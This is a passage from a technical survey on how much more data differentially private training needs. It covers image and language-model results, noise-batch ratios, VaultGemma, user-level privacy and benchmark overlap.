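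Private training can need many times more data to reach a given accuracy even when it is only slightly less accurate at the same dataset size. In one of these image tests, a model trained with ε = 1 on 500 examples per class reached 80.1% accuracy, only 3.3 percentage points below the 83.4% of a non-private model trained on the same number. But non-private training reaches 80.1% with about 41 examples per class, so private training needed about 12 times as much data for the same accuracy.

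### The ratio for image classifiers

Tobaben and colleagues took two networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a large public image collection, and fine-tuned them on 1 to 500 images per class. The table uses their results for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, when they trained only a new last layer and some scaling adjustments inside the network. Values in the private columns are interpolated between the dataset sizes they tested, with the data ratio in brackets.

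| Examples per class without privacy | Accuracy | Examples needed at ε = 8 | Examples needed at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64.8% | 25 (4.9) | 152 (30) |
| 10 | 71.8% | 41 (4.1) | 217 (22) |
| 25 | 77.6% | 70 (2.8) | 370 (15) |
| 50 | 81.4% | 145 (2.9) | over 500 (over 10) |

The ratio of private to non-private data needed tends to fall as the target accuracy rises, as the theory for convex losses predicts. Moving from ε = 8 to ε = 1 multiplies the data needed for private fine-tuning by five or six, a little less than the factor of eight that a 1/ε rule would give. The published ranges of 4 to 8 and 20 to 35 come from averaging only the comparisons with 5 and 10 non-private examples per class, where the ratio is highest. The ratio is probably lower for larger datasets.

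A stricter guarantee would require still more data. Tobaben and colleagues set δ to one divided by the number of training examples, although it should be well below that. They did not count the privacy lost in choosing settings such as the learning rate. They also defined neighbouring datasets by adding or removing one record. The definition given earlier swaps one record for another, which counts as two such changes, so ε could be twice as large under that definition.

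The data ratio hardly depended on how much the new task differed from pretraining. Tobaben and colleagues measured this difference by the share of its accuracy that a non-private model loses when only its last layer is trained. The loss is 1% for CIFAR-10 and 53% for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The ratio was about 6 at ε = 8 and 30 at ε = 1 on both easy and hard datasets. Accuracy at a fixed dataset size, however, varied widely between tasks. With 100 examples per class, the larger network exceeded 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 even at ε = 1, but reached only a little over 20% on SVHN at ε = 2. An unfamiliar task needs more examples with or without privacy, and in these tests both requirements grew by a similar factor.

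### Language models at a fixed dataset size

*Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* (2021) reports results on E2E, a task that involves turning a restaurant's details into a sentence and has about 42,000 training examples. Privacy at ε = 8 lowered the BLEU score from 69.46 to 63.19 with a pretrained GPT-2, and from 65.73 to 24.25 without pretraining. Ganesh and colleagues point out that pretraining added 3.73 points without privacy and 38.94 points with it, and they developed the basin hypothesis to explain this contrast.

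*Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models*, published the same year, reported smaller gaps for RoBERTa-Large (355 million parameters) at ε = 6.7.

| Task | Accuracy without privacy | Accuracy with privacy | Increase in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (is a film review positive?) | 96.4% | 95.3% | 31% |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 90.2% | 87.8% | 24% |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 94.7% | 90.8% | 74% |
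| QQP (do two questions mean the same?) | 92.2% | 87.4% | 62% |

With privacy, average accuracy fell by 3.1 points, from 93.4% to 90.3%. Because the non-private models made few errors, this drop raised the average error rate by almost half, from 6.6% to 9.7%. These results don't show how much more data private training needs, because they include no scores for non-private training on smaller samples.

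Two results on MNLI roughly show how private accuracy grows with data. RoBERTa-Large reached 87.8% with the full training set of about 393,000 sentence pairs, while *DP-SelFT* reports about 80% for the same model at ε = 5 with only 1,024 private examples. Nearly 400 times as much private data came with about eight more points of accuracy. However, the two papers used different methods and values of ε, and the 1,024-example runs also included some non-private training steps.

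Developers can now train much larger models privately. Ganesh and colleagues mention private fine-tuning of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 at ε = 1. But larger models have not removed the gap, and *DP-SelFT* still described it as substantial in 2026.

Larger models do not always do better after private fine-tuning. *SynBench* (2025) compares synthetic text from privately fine-tuned Llama models with one, three and eight billion parameters. MAUVE, a measure of how closely generated text resembles real text, rose with model size from 0.42 to 0.55 on one dataset, rose slightly on another and did not increase on a third.

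### Why more records help twice

In DP-SGD, the noise multiplier is the standard deviation of the noise added to the sum of a batch's clipped gradients, measured in units of the clipping limit. Dividing the multiplier by the batch size gives the noise in the average gradient. McKenna, Huang and colleagues call this the noise-batch ratio and found it a better predictor of how well a model will learn than the multiplier alone (*Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, 2025).

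More records lower the sampling error, as they do without privacy. They also allow larger batches at the same ε. A program called a privacy accountant calculates ε from the noise multiplier, the number of steps, δ, and the probability that a batch includes any given record. If a hospital doubles both its notes and its batch size, that probability stays the same. With the other three inputs unchanged, ε also stays the same, but the noise-batch ratio halves.

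In the published settings for RoBERTa-Large, training on all four tasks used batches of 2,000 examples and 20 passes through the data, with ε = 6.7.

- **SST-2** has about 67,000 examples and needed a noise multiplier of 0.92. The noise-batch ratio was 0.92/2,000 = 0.00046.
- **MNLI** has almost six times as many examples and needed a multiplier of only 0.65, even though it took almost six times as many steps and had a smaller δ. The noise-batch ratio was 0.65/2,000 = 0.000325, or 29% lower.
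- **A version of SST-2 with six times as many reviews** could use batches of 12,000. Training would still take about 670 steps, and the multiplier could stay at 0.92 for the same ε and δ. The noise-batch ratio would be 0.92/12,000 = 0.000077, one-sixth of the original.

Larger batches also help when the number of records stays the same, but only up to a point. McKenna and colleagues put this point at a batch size of roughly n√(ε/T), for n records and T steps. With ε = 8 and 500 steps, the benefit starts to fade at batches of about 1,300 for 10,000 notes and about 13,000 for 100,000 notes. The earlier formula for the noise in DP-SGD does not contain the batch size because it applies to batches of roughly this size or larger. In smaller batches, the noise multiplier cannot fall enough to make up for dividing the noise by a smaller batch size.

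Experiments with small batches can therefore exaggerate how much private training harms a model. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) describes tests on four models with one to two billion parameters, all with batches of 64. At the same noise multiplier, a batch of 64 has 31 times the noise-batch ratio of a batch of 2,000. The tests include a run with clipping but no noise, which helps separate the harm caused by clipping from the harm caused by noise.

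### Training from scratch

Without public pretraining, a language model needs far more private data. McKenna and colleagues trained BERT models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters to fill in missing words, using 18 noise levels. They then used a privacy accountant to estimate the lowest achievable loss for a given ε and number of people, assuming each person contributes one text and computing power is sufficient.

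| People | ε = 1 | ε = 4 | ε = 16 | ε = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7.28 | 6.65 | 5.60 | 4.63 |
| 1 million | 5.89 | 4.62 | 3.61 | 2.82 |
| 10 million | 3.73 | 2.81 | 2.15 | 1.66 |
| 100 million | 2.26 | 1.66 | 1.32 | 1.23 |
| 1 billion | 1.36 | 1.23 | 1.22 | 1.20 |

At a loss of 6.65, the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 770 equally likely words, compared with about five at a loss of 1.66. With ε = 4, reducing the loss from 6.65 to 1.66 takes data from 1,000 times as many people.

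The table also shows that more data can make up for stronger privacy. Data from one million people at ε = 4 gives almost the same loss as data from 100,000 people at ε = 64, and the same holds for the next two rows. Over this range, ten times as many people compensate for a sixteen-fold reduction in ε.

These losses are estimates from fitted curves. All the training runs used batches of 1,024 examples, while the best settings for most of the table need batches of 10,000 to a million. McKenna and colleagues assumed that only the noise-batch ratio would matter. When they tested this on the smallest model, batches of 128 or 512 sometimes gave a lower loss than larger ones at the same ratio, and they could not explain why.

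Extra computing power can make up for missing data only up to a point. With 100 million people and ε = 1, the loss stops improving once the model has about 130 million parameters. Without privacy, larger models and longer training keep helping far beyond this scale. Private training also works best with small models that process a lot of text. For ε between 1 and 10, the best ratio is typically between 1,000 and 100,000 tokens of training text per parameter, compared with the usual rule of about 20 without privacy.

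McKenna and colleagues estimate that training a model with a billion parameters would need data from a billion people at ε of about 10. Without privacy, about two billion examples would be enough for a model 20 times as large. McKenna and colleagues leave scaling laws for fine-tuning to future work, so none of these figures measures how much more data private training needs when the model starts from public pretraining.

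A team at Google used this research to train VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters, from scratch at ε = 2. According to *VaultGemma* (2025), it was the largest open-weight model trained entirely with differential privacy when it came out. Training took 100,000 steps, each using about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, for a total of about 53,000 tokens per parameter. The noise multiplier was 0.614, which gives a noise-batch ratio of about 0.0000012. Across all billion parameters, the noise in the average gradient had a length of about 0.04, while each clipped gradient had a length of at most 1.

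The table compares VaultGemma's accuracy with that of two non-private models.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| SIQA (reasoning about social situations) | 46.2% | 49.3% | not reported |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

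The VaultGemma team concludes that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from five years earlier. VaultGemma's relative gap to Gemma 3 is by far the largest on factual questions, which fits the theory that privacy makes rare facts especially hard to learn. But privacy may not be the only cause. Ramesh and colleagues point out that VaultGemma has no non-private counterpart trained on matching data. It also uses the older Gemma 2 training data and recipe, with shorter sequences.

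In return, VaultGemma reproduced no memorised text in the team's test. They gave it 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checked whether it continued with the next 50. Every non-private Gemma model they tested reproduced some of its training text.

### Counting patients instead of notes

VaultGemma's guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens. The team sampled some documents up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate record. Group privacy therefore guarantees only ε = 14 for all seven copies together, and δ grows from 1.1 × 10^(−10) to about 2 × 10^(−5). The true privacy loss may be much smaller, but group privacy does not guarantee that.

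The same problem arises when one patient has many notes. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) points out that record-level privacy gives the weakest protection to the people who contribute the most records. User-level privacy gives everyone the same guarantee by defining neighbouring datasets as those that differ in all of one person's records.

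Suppose a hospital has 10,000 notes from 1,000 patients, with ten notes each. If it protects single notes at ε = 8, group privacy guarantees only ε = 80 for a patient. To guarantee ε = 8 for each patient, the hospital can combine the gradients from all of a patient's notes and clip the total. The number of records, n, is then 1,000 patients instead of 10,000 notes, so by the usual 1/(εn) rule the privacy error is about ten times as large. To bring the error back to its original level, the hospital needs 10,000 patients, or 100,000 notes at ten per patient. Collecting more notes from the same patients still reduces sampling error, but hardly reduces the privacy noise.

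McKenna and colleagues likewise say that when each person contributes several examples, their scaling laws should use the number of people in place of the number of examples.

Tobaben and colleagues tested user-level privacy on FLAIR, a set of about 400,000 photographs from some 50,000 people. At ε = 2, their best model's average precision was 59%, compared with 74.7% without privacy.

### Do benchmarks show learning from private data?

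Private fine-tuning may appear to need little extra data if the model's pretraining data included the benchmark or something very like it. The private examples may then only draw out what the model learned in pretraining, and a hospital whose notes are unlike the pretraining data could need much more data. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022), in *Considerations for Differentially Private Learning with Large-Scale Public Pretraining*, objected that research on private learning relies too heavily on such benchmarks.

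*SynBench* offers some evidence that overlap with the pretraining data affects results. On two datasets with no detected overlap, training small adapters beat training the whole model at every ε. On two datasets with detected overlap, training the whole model was usually better. The dataset on which larger models helped most also had the most estimated overlap. Four datasets are too few to establish that overlap caused these differences, but developers could pick the wrong method if they rely on results from datasets whose overlap differs from that of their own data.

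One remedy is to also report the model's score before fine-tuning. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) does this for two models fine-tuned on clinical text. Fine-tuning lowered Qwen-3-0.6B's scores on all four medical tests, with or without privacy, so a private score close to the non-private one would not show how well private training teaches these tasks. Ordinary fine-tuning did improve GPT-2's scores on three of the four tests, so its lower private scores on those tests were a real loss.

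Other results show that private fine-tuning can teach a model something new. In the same paper, privately trained GPT-2 models predicted clinical notes better than the original model. They did almost equally well on notes they had trained on and notes they had not, so the improvement did not come from memorising individual notes. In the Wikipedia tests by Ramesh and colleagues, GPT-J gained some accuracy on new science topics. In the image tests by Tobaben and colleagues, private accuracy was much lower on tasks far from the pretraining data, but the data ratio was about the same. Overlap with the pretraining data may therefore distort the reported accuracy more than it distorts the ratio, although no one has shown this for language models.

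### Is web data public?

Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini also object that people whose personal information appears in pretraining data have not necessarily agreed to its use in a language model, and may not have posted it online themselves. Private fine-tuning does not protect this information. The VaultGemma team warns that calling a privately fine-tuned model "private" can create a false sense of security, because an attacker may still extract text that it memorised in pretraining.

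*Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models* replies that any privacy loss from pretraining has already happened once a developer releases the pretrained model. A hospital that fine-tunes the model does not make that loss worse. But this argument does not justify pretraining the next model on the same kind of data.

Training entirely with differential privacy, as was done for VaultGemma, addresses the objection more fully, at least for text that does not recur across many sequences. If web text needs protection, the data ratio must count its records as private examples too, and the extra data that privacy requires is closer to the amount for training from scratch than to the gaps in fine-tuning experiments.

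### Do the results replicate?

Noise makes the results of private training vary more between runs, so a lucky run can look like a better method. Private training is also slower, which discourages repeated tests. Bao and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning*, re-tested 11 recent methods that their developers had presented as the best available. Their results were consistent with the original papers for all 11, but on other datasets or models only seven methods fully delivered the claimed improvements. The others had often been tested in a single run, on a narrow set of tasks, or without checking which component produced the gain.

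All these tests used images, so they do not give a failure rate for language models. They support the finding that private training can reach the reported accuracy in the original settings. It is uncertain whether a particular method will help with new data, such as a hospital's notes.

Research on language models has had a similar problem with training settings. *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models* initially reported an average accuracy of only 68.5% for private training of all the parameters in RoBERTa-base, compared with about 87% for adapters. *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* then showed that training all the parameters could do about as well as adapters with larger batches and more precise arithmetic. The developers of the adapter method accepted this explanation and found that the new settings improved their own results by about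 one point. Most of the gap of nearly 19 points came from the settings, so a data ratio measured with the original ones would have greatly overstated how much more data private training needs.
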